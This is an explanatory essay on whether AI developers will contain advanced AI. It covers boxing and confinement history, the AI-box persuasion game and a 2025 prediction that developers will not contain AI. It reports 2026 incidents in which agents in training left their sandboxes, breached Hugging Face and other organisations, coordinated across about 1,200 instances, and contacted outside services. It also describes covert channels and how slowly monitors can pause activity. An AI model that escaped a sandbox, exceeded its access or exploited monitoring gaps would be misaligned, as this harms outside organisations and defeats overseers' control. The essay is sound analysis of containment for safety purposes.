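# Whether developers will contain advanced AI, and what follows for catastrophe scenarios if they do not

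## What containing an AI system means

AI containment is the practice of limiting, from outside, what an AI system can reach or affect. Older writing calls it boxing or confinement. An engineer can contain a system by running it on a computer with no network connection, or by withholding the password to the company's files. These limits do not depend on the system's goals, so they should hold whether the system has harmful aims or has misread its instructions.

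Containment matters to people who study catastrophic risk because an AI system can do damage only through some connection to the world. They call a chain of steps from a system to a catastrophe a route, and many routes pass through a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop the system. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, summed up the story told in most discussion until then: a research group builds an AI, which becomes superintelligent (far more capable than people across the board), escapes from its creators and takes over the world. Escape is a large part of that story, but a system that developers never contain does not have to escape, and a less capable one might be enough to do harm. Whether developers will contain AI is a question about how companies and governments will behave, and answering it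 requires a definition of containment precise enough for an outsider to tell whether anyone attempted it.

### Containment and its neighbours

Butler Lampson stated the core of the definition in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), before anyone applied it to AI. Confinement is a constraint that someone places on a program when it runs, not part of the program, so the same program can be confined in one run and unconfined in another.

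Several other safety measures superficially resemble containment. Suppose a company has assigned an agent, a model that uses tools to take actions over many steps rather than only answering questions, to fix a fault in the billing software. The customer database is on the same network.

Alignment concerns the agent's goals. A well-aligned agent would leave the database alone even if it had full access. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, so the agent should refuse a user who asks for the customers' card numbers. Monitoring means that a person or a second program watches the agent and raises an alarm when records start being transferred. Containment means that the agent's machine has no connection to the database, direct or indirect. Access restriction applies to people and organisations. The developer decides who may use the agent and whether anyone else may hold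 a copy of the model behind it.

Refusal training is easy to confuse with containment because both prevent some actions, but a refusal comes from the model itself and lasts only as long as the model's dispositions do. It can fail if a user finds the right wording or if the training was flawed. By contrast, a system with no network connection can't reach the internet, whatever a user types.

Monitoring is harder to classify because only some forms of it limit what an agent can affect. A log that someone reads a week later does not, though it may help catch a fault the next time. A monitor that holds each action until it passes a check does, and can fairly be counted as containment for as long as it can block actions. Many real systems fall between these two, with an alarm that usually goes off in time for the action to be stopped.

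### The four boundaries

A developer can set limits in training and testing, in its own use of the model, in its products, and in its decisions about who may use or copy the model. Much current training is reinforcement learning, in which a scoring program rewards the model for completing tasks. The model usually does these tasks in a sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment. An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer system and the outside. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its model for its own work, often before release. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.

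| Boundary | A strict setting | A loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | The sandbox sits behind an air gap | The sandbox has an open internet connection, so that the model can download software |
| Use inside the developer | The model drafts changes to code, and an engineer reads and applies each one | The model works under an engineer's own account and changes live systems by itself |
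| Products | A chat window takes in text and gives back text | An assistant reads the user's email and calendar, browses the web and sends messages |
| Who may use or copy the model | The weights stay on guarded machines, and only vetted organisations can send queries | The developer publishes the weights for anyone to download |

Most real settings fall between full containment and none. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have both long warned of extinction from AI, describes models that have no internet access while they train, although the computers they train on do. At the strictest extreme, the computers would sit under a dozen metres of concrete with nobody allowed near them, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such an AI would be safe but useless. A developer who wants any use from a system therefore has to leave some channel open,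 so saying that a developer "contains" its AI doesn't specify how strictly or against what.

Developers decide on each boundary separately. A company could test a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at the time, behind an air gap, and a month later sell it as an assistant with access to millions of inboxes. The question "does this company contain its AI?" can therefore have up to four answers. Internal deployment is the hardest for outsiders to check, because there is no product for them to buy or inspect.

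Limits on who may use or copy the model apply to people, so by the definition above they are access restriction, not containment proper. They are included here because a developer who publishes a model's weights also gives up control of the other boundaries. Anyone who downloads such an open-weight model chooses the sandbox, the tools and the level of supervision for that copy, and the developer cannot recall it.

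### How to judge an attempt

Developers say a lot about safety, but some of it commits them to very little. A five-step scale helps distinguish a remark in an interview from a working barrier.

1. Stated intention: somebody with authority says that the company will isolate certain systems.
2. Written rule: a document names the systems and the limit, precisely enough that an employee could be in breach of it.
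3. Implementation: engineers have built the limit and it is running.
4. Testing: somebody has tried to find out whether it holds, for instance by red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses.
5. Persistence: the limit stays in place when it costs money or time.

The steps need not come in order. A small team may run every experiment in a careful sandbox without having a containment policy, while a large one may have a detailed policy and a sandbox that nobody has checked in months. Persistence is the most informative step and the hardest to observe, because it can be seen only when the limit gets in somebody's way. A company shows much more by keeping its air gap when a rival is about to release first and its own researchers complain that every download takes a day than by keeping it in a quiet month.

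Lampson warned at the start of research on confinement that enforcing it could be expensive. He described limiting the amount that can leak as a cheaper option for a customer willing to accept some leakage. A sandbox that can reach only a short list of approved websites involves a similar trade-off. It still counts as an attempt at containment, though a looser one, provided that somebody chose the list and checks that it works.

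Attempting containment is different from achieving it, and either can happen without the other. A chat model has very little reach if its developer has not yet built any tools for it, but nobody chose that limit, and it disappears once the developer adds them. An attempt can also fail even though every technical limit holds. Sotala describes an AI that is confined but in effect in control. Officially it only advises a corporation, but its advice has never been wrong, and no employee wants to risk their job by going against it. The system exerts its influence through people, whom the technical limits do not cover.

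The scale is harder to apply when a sandbox is connected to the internet by mistake. Suppose a laboratory tests a new model in an environment that everyone involved believes is offline, but one wrong setting has left a connection open. For several weeks, the model can reach outside machines.

This laboratory had the intention to contain its system, and it also had the rule if its procedures called for isolated testing. It had most of the implementation, since its engineers built a sandbox but got one setting wrong. The weak step was testing. An engineer can often find an open connection by trying to load a web page from inside the sandbox, so the fact that nobody found this one for several weeks suggests that nobody tried, or that somebody tried once and the setting changed afterwards. The laboratory's persistence in containment is unknown until it finds the fault. It can then halt the tests,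 accept a delay of some days and check its other sandboxes, or it can close the one connection and carry on.

The laboratory should be classed as having attempted containment and failed. The case is evidence that developers are willing to contain their systems, though this one was rather careless about it. Its intent makes no difference to what the model could have reached, because an accidental connection carries the same traffic as a deliberate one. A laboratory that opened the connection on purpose so that its model could fetch software should be classed differently, because it made no attempt at isolation, even if its staff call the environment a sandbox. A second accident of the same type at the same laboratory, with no new check in between, would be reason to move it down the scale.

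### Where the idea of the box came from

Lampson, who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, wrote his note about shared computers, not intelligent machines. On a shared computer, a customer can run a program that belongs to someone else. If the program calculates taxes, the customer has to give it private figures, which it may pass back to its owner. Such a leak is harder to detect than a calculation error, because the error appears in the results while the leak generally leaves no trace.

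Much of the note lists ways a program can leak data. The program can write the figures to a file that its owner reads later, or encode a few digits in the bill. It can also vary its load on the machine, so that another program running at the same time picks up a signal from the changes in speed. Lampson called this last method a covert channel, because nobody designed it to carry information. Forbidding the confined program to call any other program would close every path, but he thought this "quite impractical", since even routine requests to the operating system can carry a signal. His workable version allows calls to programs that are themselves confined or that the customer trusts. The customer also decides in advance what goes into the bill and what load the program puts on the machine, and the operating system enforces this, slowing the program down if necessary. He admitted that no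 rigorous method was likely to find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

In Lampson's setting, the customer wants the program confined because the secrets inside the box are the customer's own. An AI developer, by contrast, wrote the program and earns more when it can do more, and much of the harm from a leak would fall on other people. Writers on AI took techniques for building a box from the computer-security literature, but that literature's explanation of who would want one does not apply to AI developers.

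By 2002, some people were proposing to keep AI in a box. They argued that sealed hardware, with a single text channel to the original programmer, would keep a superhuman AI safe until its makers felt sure of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would talk its way out. When they said they could just say no, he proposed a game he called the AI-box experiment. He would play the AI and a sceptic would play the gatekeeper, in a private chat lasting at least two hours. Yudkowsky would pay if the gatekeeper had not let him out by the end. He staked $10 in the first run, with Nathan Russell in March 2002, and $20 in the second, with David McFadzean that July.

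He wrote down a fuller protocol after the second run and says he had followed its rules for the AI's side in both runs. The player in the AI's role may not offer real money or make real threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the wrong phrase does not count as a win, because the gatekeeper has to decide voluntarily to open the box. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including refusing without giving a reason, but has to keep talking. Afterwards neither player reveals anything except the outcome.

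In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* Yudkowsky writes that he won such a game. He says the other player staked $20 and he staked nothing, but on the 2002 page the only payment is from the AI player to a gatekeeper who holds out, so either he means another game or the two accounts disagree. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right, because there had been two runs when he wrote the page, the transcripts are secret, and he played only against people who advocated boxing and could not imagine losing. A win shows that one confident person changed their mind, but not how often trained staff would.

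The rules also reflect what people in 2002 assumed about developers. The gatekeeper is a single person who knows the project well and has sole authority to release the AI. Yudkowsky remarks that, where security is lax, a real AI might instead persuade "a night janitor with a cellphone", but he leaves that out of the game. The experiment therefore assumes a well-built box and an attentive guard, and tests only whether the AI can persuade the guard. Yudkowsky was arguing with people who proposed building the box, so the question of whether developers would bother to build one did not come up.

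The philosopher David Chalmers gave the idea its best-known name, the "leakproof singularity". A "singularity" here is a runaway process in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. According to a blog report of a talk he gave, *the leakproof singularity* (2009), Chalmers argued that simulating evolution inside a virtual world that humans create and monitor was both the most likely and the safest way to reach machines far beyond human intelligence. One of his rules was "no red pills", after the pill in *The Matrix* that lets people out of the simulation.

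In the version he published in 2010, Chalmers distinguished internal constraints, which shape an AI's own capacities and values, from external ones, which govern its relation to us and include the leakproof world. He then argued that a completely leakproof world would be pointless, because the AI in it would have no effect on people. For the AI to be of any use, people must at least observe it, and observation lets information out. People also control the exit, and a sufficiently intelligent system that understood human psychology could work out what would make them open it. Its makers would therefore have to stop information from leaking in as well. They could not converse with the system or let it read human texts, and they would have to avoid design quirks that hint at a designer. Present-day language models cannot meet that condition, because developers train them on human writing.

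Chalmers concluded that confining a superintelligence in this way is almost certainly impossible. He still recommended virtual worlds for earlier and weaker systems, since they would give people time to observe the systems before granting them any control over our world. If the systems proved benign, their makers could open the barriers in stages, allowing limited communication first and physical action later. He paid more attention to whether developers would be willing to contain their systems than later summaries of this literature suggest. He wrote that it was far from clear that anyone would be in a position to impose such constraints, and that financial, intellectual or military competition might push developers to ignore them. He then set these practical questions aside and discussed what would be desirable in principle.

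An oracle AI, as *Thinking inside the box* defines it, does not act in the world except by answering questions. In that 2012 paper, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom reviewed ways of controlling such a system and found the exercise discouraging. They thought designers should always use physical controls but that these would not be enough, and they warned against relying on a virtual world to contain the AI. They still saw reasons to think an oracle would be safer than an unrestricted AI. Their advice helps only if developers are willing to follow it, which means giving up useful capabilities. For example, an oracle can tell an engineer what is wrong with the billing software, but it cannot log in and repair it.

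Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, treats boxing as one form of capability control. As an EA Forum entry summarises it, capability control restricts what an AI can do, while motivation selection restricts what it wants to do. Capability control is broader than containment. Besides boxing, it includes incentive methods, which give the system reasons of its own to behave; stunting, which weakens it internally; and tripwires, which detect an attempted breach and react to it. Boxing is containment as defined here, and so is a tripwire if it can stop the action in time. Incentives are excluded because they work only through the system's goals.

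Timing was central for Bostrom. A commentary on his book, published by the IEET, an institute for ethics and emerging technologies, says the controls have to be in place before a system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it might have so large an advantage that nobody could impose them. Somebody must therefore build the containment early, while the system still looks manageable and containment looks like an unnecessary expense. Yet Bostrom framed the control problem as one between a principal and an agent, and *Superintelligence* (2020), a post on his ninth chapter, describes the danger that the agent may stop serving the principal's interests. In that framing, the principal already wants control and lacks only the means.

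Sotala wrote in 2018 that the standard scenario assumes that developers want to keep the AI strictly under control and that the AI has a motive to break free. He also raised the possibility that its creators would release it voluntarily. In 2002, Yudkowsky argued about whether the person guarding an AI would keep refusing to let it out. He and Soares now say that developers will not confine the AI at all.

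## The prediction that developers will not contain AI

Yudkowsky and Soares make this prediction in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they answer the question *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* with "They won't." They add that a box would not work even if developers built one. Only the first claim is a prediction about companies, and an outsider can check it without knowing how capable a superintelligence would be.

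The prediction is hard to check as written because Yudkowsky and Soares give no date and do not say which systems they mean. Taken literally, "They won't" was false on the day they published it, because developers were already running model-written code in sandboxes, and they themselves say that companies sometimes try to limit what such code can do. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to mean that no leading developer will keep a limit on its most capable systems once the limit significantly reduces usefulness or speed. On the five-step scale, this is a prediction about persistence. It could turn out wrong, but limits that don't reduce usefulness or speed would not count as evidence against it.

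### From "would it hold?" to "will anyone build it?"

Yudkowsky and Soares recall a debate from about 2010 in which sceptics said that nobody would be dumb enough to give an advanced AI much freedom. The sceptics expected its makers to lock it away and let it deal only with trained and suitably paranoid gatekeepers. The dispute was mostly about whether this confinement would work, which the AI-box experiment was also meant to illustrate. Yudkowsky and Soares now call the idea that laboratories might try it "rather quaint".

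The turning point came on 23 March 2023, when OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT, less than four months after releasing the chatbot. Plugins let the model look up web pages, run code it had written and use other companies' services, for example to search for flights or order groceries. OpenAI had already built a research model that browsed the web in 2021, and Microsoft had put a chatbot into its Bing search engine a month before the plugins. But now the best-known developer was offering such connections as a product and inviting other companies to add more, without anyone having to trick it into doing so.

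OpenAI did set limits. The browsing tool could fetch pages but not submit forms, and the model's code ran in a sandbox without internet access. This was a loose attempt at containment, as defined so far. People who worried about AI risk disagreed about how much protection a read-only connection gave. Some asked whether a model that can fetch pages is already uncontained, since each request also sends data to the site. Others would have accepted read-only access if companies had published the limit and shown that it held. The other companies' plugins made this dispute less important, because a service that orders groceries acts on the world no matter how restricted the browser is.

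A defender of the launch could reply that the models of 2023 were too weak to do much damage, and that it is better to find the faults in a connection while they can do little harm. That argument is fair for 2023 but becomes poor at some level of capability, and anyone who relies on it should say what that level is.

The launch changed what both sides needed to explain. The sceptics had been wrong about how cautious developers would be, and the people who had spent years showing that an AI could escape containment had been criticising a safeguard that the leading company did not intend to build for its products. The new question was why the company did not intend to build it, and the usual answers rest on several premises, each of which can be false independently of the others.

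### A sealed system is of little use

Yudkowsky and Soares call a fully sealed AI useless because companies build AI to achieve things that people can't, such as curing cancer. They then consider an AI that is allowed to talk to only one person, Alice. To get new technology from it, Alice will almost certainly have to carry out steps she does not fully understand, because people could otherwise have invented the technology themselves. The AI then in effect acts through her, without having to manipulate her or break any technical limit.

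This is a strong argument against hoping for a superintelligence that is both sealed and useful. It is a weaker reason to expect that developers won't contain the systems they have, because a developer can choose among many levels of access, and the last bit of access may add very little. If a model designs an enzyme, chemists need to get the design and test it, but neither step requires the model to have a live internet connection. The prediction depends on how much a company gives up at the level of isolation actually proposed, which varies a lot from one level to another.

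A developer that contained the AI it uses internally would probably lose a great deal. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour, according to company figures that Fortune (2026) reported. The figure measures effort rather than results, so it does not mean that research went four times as fast. But agents can do this work only if they have access to the company's code and experiments, and a company that cut them off would presumably lose most of the work. In products, the motive for giving AI access is revenue. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an assistant earns more if it can read email and search the web, and that Microsoft and Apple were already building AI with access to email, photos and calendars into their software and devices.

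The premise is weakest for training. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that when OpenAI moved its frontier training offline in October 2026, it said live internet access was not necessary for training or for most evaluation. Its models practise on stored copies of web pages instead. OpenAI has an interest in playing down the restriction's drawbacks, and UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* notes that nobody yet knows how well the method works compared with the open web. Still, OpenAI sells agents that browse the web, and if any training required live access, one would expect it to be the training of those agents.

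### A developer who seals its system loses to one who does not

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if one company kept its AI tightly constrained, control of the future would go to a different AI, built by somebody more reckless. This requires that open access give the rival a significant lead and that the rival keep its own access open. A company may also leave its AI unrestricted simply because its managers are convinced that no rival would follow if they restricted it, in which case they will never find out whether they were right.

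Some of OpenAI's actions in 2026 are hard to reconcile with the view that developers are simply racing. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, a then-unreleased model, had "critical" cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its own rules required, and that it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned frontier training run was still on hold.

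Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, had begun restricting internet access for its newest models shortly before OpenAI announced offline training, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access*. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* dates Anthropic's step two weeks before the announcement and describes it more narrowly, as covering internal evaluations. On either account, two leading developers moved to restrict internet access within weeks of each other, as one would expect if a company loses less by staying off the live web when its main competitor does the same.

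None of this refutes the premise. Two weeks is a short pause even in this industry, and both companies acted after a run of embarrassing incidents, when restraint also had some value for their reputations. More importantly, the argument requires only one reckless rival, and restraint at OpenAI and Anthropic does not bind a third developer. It would take much longer than a few months to see whether any developer stays open and overtakes the others as a result.

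### Access grows by small steps

A company may stop containing its AI system without ever deciding to. It might first give an assistant a search tool, and some months later access to the user's mailbox. Users might then get tired of approving every message, so the company lets the next version send mail by itself. Each change is minor compared with what the assistant could already do.

The way laboratories work makes this plausible for training too. UNN reports that an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, whose job the company has confirmed, explained on X that training runs need access to many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers are constantly building, changing and testing the environments. With so many people making changes, training runs can easily end up with a total level of access that nobody chose.

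The clean-up after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 fits this picture. OpenAI says it immediately paused frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, but then had to check workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. It also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and cut back standing privileges (access rights that stay in force even when unused). Its monitoring had focused on the runs it thought riskiest and had not covered all use of models with tools. OpenAI would have had less to discover if it had set its level of access deliberately.

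Outsiders also lost track of whether models had internet access during training. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who are critical of the companies, said that models train without it, which was either already wrong or became wrong soon afterwards. OpenAI said in an October 2026 post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), that it had "removed live internet access for all frontier models during training", so at least some of them must have had it.

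Drift can't be the whole explanation, though, because the plugins launch and the move to offline training each had a date and an announcement. The move to offline training also shows that a company can reverse many small steps with one large one, but that reversal affected training, where the company has no customers. Removing a connection from a product takes away something that people have paid for and may have built their work around, so small steps in products are probably much harder to undo.

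### Isolation is expensive

OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that meeting its new security standards had incurred "great cost and delays" to frontier research, but it gave no amount. The 20% figure in the same statement is about monitoring, not the effect of these standards.

OpenAI said that its monitoring programs add roughly 20% to the inference compute they monitor, meaning the compute used to run a model rather than to adjust its weights. It added that the figure varies substantially by workload. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company did not say what share of its total compute it monitors, so the overall increase is unknown. If monitored runs made up a quarter of the total, monitoring would add about 5% to it. Fortune (2026) described the figure more loosely as an additional 20% burden on aspects of training, which makes it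 sound as if training itself now took a fifth more compute.

The 20% is evidence of what a developer will pay to monitor its models, but this money does not buy isolation. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. This system helps people respond, but an activity may run for most of an hour before staff pause it, and the system does not restrict what the model can reach in the meantime.

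Leaving systems connected also costs money. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on compute alone to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. This estimate leaves out staff time, research delays and whatever Hugging Face lost. Hugging Face's losses matter most for the prediction, because a developer that weighs the cost of isolation only against its own losses will isolate its systems too little.

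Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the most pessimistic view of how burdensome containment would be when he spoke to Fortune in October 2026. According to UNN's account of his remarks, cutting AI data centres off from the internet would more or less require research teams to work inside them, in Iowa or elsewhere. Adler considered this a huge overhead and was not sure that the gain in security would justify it for a company that did it alone. His doubt therefore rests on both the burden of containment and competition between developers, and it would be smaller if every developer had to do the same.

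Some people in computer security think isolation is more ordinary than this prediction implies. Rafe Pilling, who directs threat intelligence at a unit of the security company Sophos, told IT Brew that the kind of test that led to the Hugging Face break-in should run in an environment "completely air-gapped away from the internet". Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that high-security tests routinely run behind a hardware data diode, a device that lets data through in only one direction. He thinks the agents did not need even indirect access to a download service, because they could have asked people or other agents outside the sandbox to fetch software and put it where they could read it but not change it.

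Pilling and Keirstead, who both work for security companies, were talking about tests of hacking ability. A developer can put a few such tests behind special hardware without much trouble. Doing the same for thousands of training environments that researchers modify every day is a much larger job. The anonymous engineer, who works for the company whose sandbox had failed, made this point when he denied that a sandbox is a simple answer.

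OpenAI then adopted a much cheaper measure than the one Adler had described. Clubic reports that its researchers still run their experiments remotely, while the models can access only the offline copy of the web. This is not an air gap, because the data centre remains connected to its operators and a flaw in the barrier could in principle expose the internet again. But it removes the models' ordinary route to the internet without moving anyone to Iowa. The premise is therefore right about complete isolation, which no leading developer is known to have adopted for all its frontier training. But OpenAI did adopt partial isolation, despite a cost it described as high.

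### Did the prediction help to fulfil itself?

Some critics in the AI safety community partly blame the people who made the prediction. They say Yudkowsky's argument that boxes fail was so persuasive that others stopped proposing them. Safety advocates concentrated on alignment, and companies connected their models to the internet without organised opposition. These critics wonder whether a campaign for boxing might have delayed the plugins by a year or two. They also object to Yudkowsky's standard, because a box that a superintelligence would eventually escape might still slow down a weaker system or give people a warning they would not otherwise get.

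The charge holds only if advocates gave up on containment and developers would have listened to them had they not. The literature gives only limited support for the first condition. Chalmers, like Armstrong and his co-authors, doubted that a box would hold a superintelligence but still recommended some confinement. Their advice was to build the box but not rely on it, though a developer who had only heard about the AI-box experiment might well have concluded that there was no point in building one.

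In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts what laboratories that aim to build AGI should do. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The survey ran from 26 April to 8 May 2023, starting about a month after the plugins announcement, and received 51 responses, about half of them from people who worked at such laboratories. Respondents rated 50 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

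Of the 51 respondents, 41 agreed, 27 of them strongly, that laboratories should contain models with sufficiently dangerous capabilities, "e.g. via boxing or air-gapping". Three disagreed, four were neutral and three did not know.

| What laboratories should do | Agreed | Disagreed | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain models with sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 80.4% | 5.9% | 1.33 |
| Treat internal deployments similarly to external ones | 77.8% | 8.3% | 0.97 |
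| Put safety restrictions on powerful models after deployment, for example on internet access | 98.0% | 0% | 1.80 |
| Not open-source powerful models unless they can show it is sufficiently safe | 84.3% | 13.7% | 1.25 |

(For internal deployments, only 36 people answered.)

In 2023 most of these experts said they favoured boxing, though not especially strongly. The average statement in the survey got 85.2% agreement and a mean rating of 1.39, and containment scored slightly below that. Laboratory staff rated containment 1.25 and everyone else rated it 1.41. Schuett and colleagues found no significant difference between sectors on any single statement, but with groups this small they could easily have missed one.

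The statement's wording also made it easy to accept. It applies to models with "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, so a respondent could agree strongly and still believe that no model in 2023 qualified. Schuett and colleagues, who chose whom to invite, suspect that their abstract phrasing raised agreement throughout the survey. The median respondent finished the questionnaire in 11 minutes, and agreeing with a statement in it takes much less commitment than campaigning for an air gap. The results are also dated, because people answered before agents did much of a laboratory's research.

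The survey is good evidence that experts had not turned against containment, but it does not rebut the milder charge that hardly anyone pressed for it. Still, it seems doubtful that pressure would have worked. Commercial motives are enough to explain the plugins, and OpenAI's limits on browsing and code suggest that its engineers did not think restrictions were pointless. When OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their limits in 2026, they had just had incidents that lost them money and public trust. In 2023, safety advocates would have been demanding limits without any such incidents to motivate the companies. Their demand might have produced a written rule for later models, which would have had some value.

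The prediction could also fulfil itself through its effect on developers, regardless of what advocates asked for. If well-known experts tell every developer that none will contain its AI, each has more reason to expect that its rivals won't, and so less reason to contain its own first. Nobody has measured such an effect. It would be smaller now that two leading companies have visibly restricted their own systems.

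### What would refute the prediction

Developers readily accept limits that barely hinder them, so only a limit that does hinder them can count as evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction. The limit should also remain in place after the shock that prompted it has passed, at least until a rival has gained an advantage by operating without it. The prediction could be wrong about one boundary and still be right about the others.

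OpenAI's offline rule is the first serious candidate for a counterexample in training and testing. According to Engadget, the company plans to keep the rule until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and has not described those safeguards. If OpenAI later restores access, outsiders therefore won't be able to tell whether it has met its condition or given up on it. The rule would refute the prediction if it were still in force after a competitor had trained on the live web and released a clearly better agent, and if independent testers had found that the rule held. The prediction will have been right if OpenAI goes back to the live web within a few months and publishes no test of the new safeguards.

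A company would refute the prediction about internal use if it removed its agents' standing access to code and live systems and accepted slower research as a result. A published figure such as OpenAI's ratio of agent workdays to human workdays could give a first hint if it fell or stopped growing after such a change. That would not be conclusive, because agents might do more work with narrower permissions, or less work for unrelated reasons, so someone outside the company would have to check the permissions directly.

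For a product decision to count against the prediction, a company would have to refuse, on safety grounds, to sell a connection for its most capable model that customers want and competitors offer. The refusal would have to last through at least one full round of competing releases. Holding a feature back for a few weeks of testing would not be enough, and neither would adding a confirmation prompt that users can switch off.

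Yudkowsky and Soares do not discuss the publication of weights on that page, so a test at the fourth boundary would test an extension of their view. A company that sells access to its model has commercial reasons to keep the weights secret, so its secrecy is poor evidence of caution. A better test would be whether a developer known for open-weight models withholds its best one because it considers the model too dangerous to publish, and continues to withhold it while a competitor publishes a comparable model and takes its users.

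## Isolation during training and testing

Developers train language models in stages, and isolation matters much more in some stages than in others. In pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in a stored collection of text. A program compares its predictions with the real text, and no machine runs them as commands. In reinforcement learning for agents, the model writes commands, the developer's machines run them, and a program scores the outcome. A test of an agent's abilities works the same way, except that nobody adjusts the model's weights afterwards.

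Yudkowsky and Soares's statement that models train without internet access is therefore true of pretraining, where a model cannot request a web page, but it was not true of all the reinforcement learning OpenAI was running by the summer of 2026. Yudkowsky and Soares may have meant only pretraining, or they may have assumed that laboratories were more careful with reinforcement learning than they were.

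### Practice before July 2026

At OpenAI, whether a model was isolated depended on its task. Tests of hacking ability ran in a sandbox that the company intended to keep offline. Other runs in its research clusters had tools that could reach the internet, and OpenAI paused such runs in July. An agent that practises finding obscure facts needs something to search, and the live web was already available.

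The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development only once a model's capabilities reach the top level, called Critical. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends the type of safeguard, and the company's leadership can reject the recommendation. OpenAI did not determine that its Astra model might be Critical until 7 August 2026, almost four weeks after the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. In July, its staff could therefore have run a dangerous test in a weak sandbox without violating this part of the framework.

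Some of OpenAI's earlier security work was also designed to stop human attackers rather than AI models. *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, which is about protecting AI technology from skilled attackers, expresses doubts about air gaps and prefers a form of isolation that lets AI systems work offline. *Strengthening cyber resilience* lists "egress controls", which limit the traffic leaving a network, among the foundations of the company's defences. These measures can also obstruct a model that is trying to get out, but engineers who are worried about thieves will mostly test them from the outside rather than from the inside, where a model in training starts.

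### Failed isolation and missing isolation

The break-in at Hugging Face is a clear case of failed isolation. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models were running without their usual safety guardrails because OpenAI intended them to stay in the sandbox. Developers have a reason to test without guardrails, since they learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. But OpenAI had given up the guardrails because it trusted the sandbox, so little protection remained when the sandbox failed. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also got into four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

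The agents were also not isolated from each other. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The result was closer to one large joint effort than to 1,200 independent attempts, which made it more dangerous and harder to interpret.

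Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI, which was running the test, established that its own agents had probably carried it out.

OpenAI did better in an incident on September 20. A mistake in the company's own configuration gave a research model in training limited internet access, and the model contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI had intended the environment to be offline, so this too was failed isolation. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI says that its monitor, a second model that follows the actions of the one in training, caught the incident. This is the company's own account, but it fits the timing, since OpenAI had greatly expanded its monitoring a month before.

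Anthropic's tests failed in a similar way. On 30 July, the company disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Software that Mythos 5 had put in a public code repository ran on 15 systems. If the evaluations were misconfigured, Anthropic presumably meant them to avoid real targets. The case resembles the imaginary laboratory with one wrong setting, except that the breaches involved more than one model and began months before anyone outside the company heard of them. Anthropic went public two weeks after Hugging Face did, and that news may have prompted it to search its own records.

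Other incidents probably involved no barrier that could fail. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI заявляє, що більше не навчатиме свої моделі штучного інтелекту*, describes months in which models doing training tasks broke into outside systems to look for answers and worked together on little-known forums. Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* mentions a German-language website that OpenAI's agents hijacked. For this to continue for months, sandboxes would have had to fail repeatedly. A much simpler explanation is that the runs had internet access by design, as some did, and nothing outside the model prevented it from attacking a site it was only supposed to read. Those runs had little containment at the network level, even if staff called the environment a sandbox.

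Some cases can't be sorted this way. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists an Australian government website among the targets of OpenAI's agents, and that case could belong to either group. Engadget counts Google among the companies with reports of misbehaving AI, but we can't tell from a report of misbehaviour whether anyone had tried to isolate the model.

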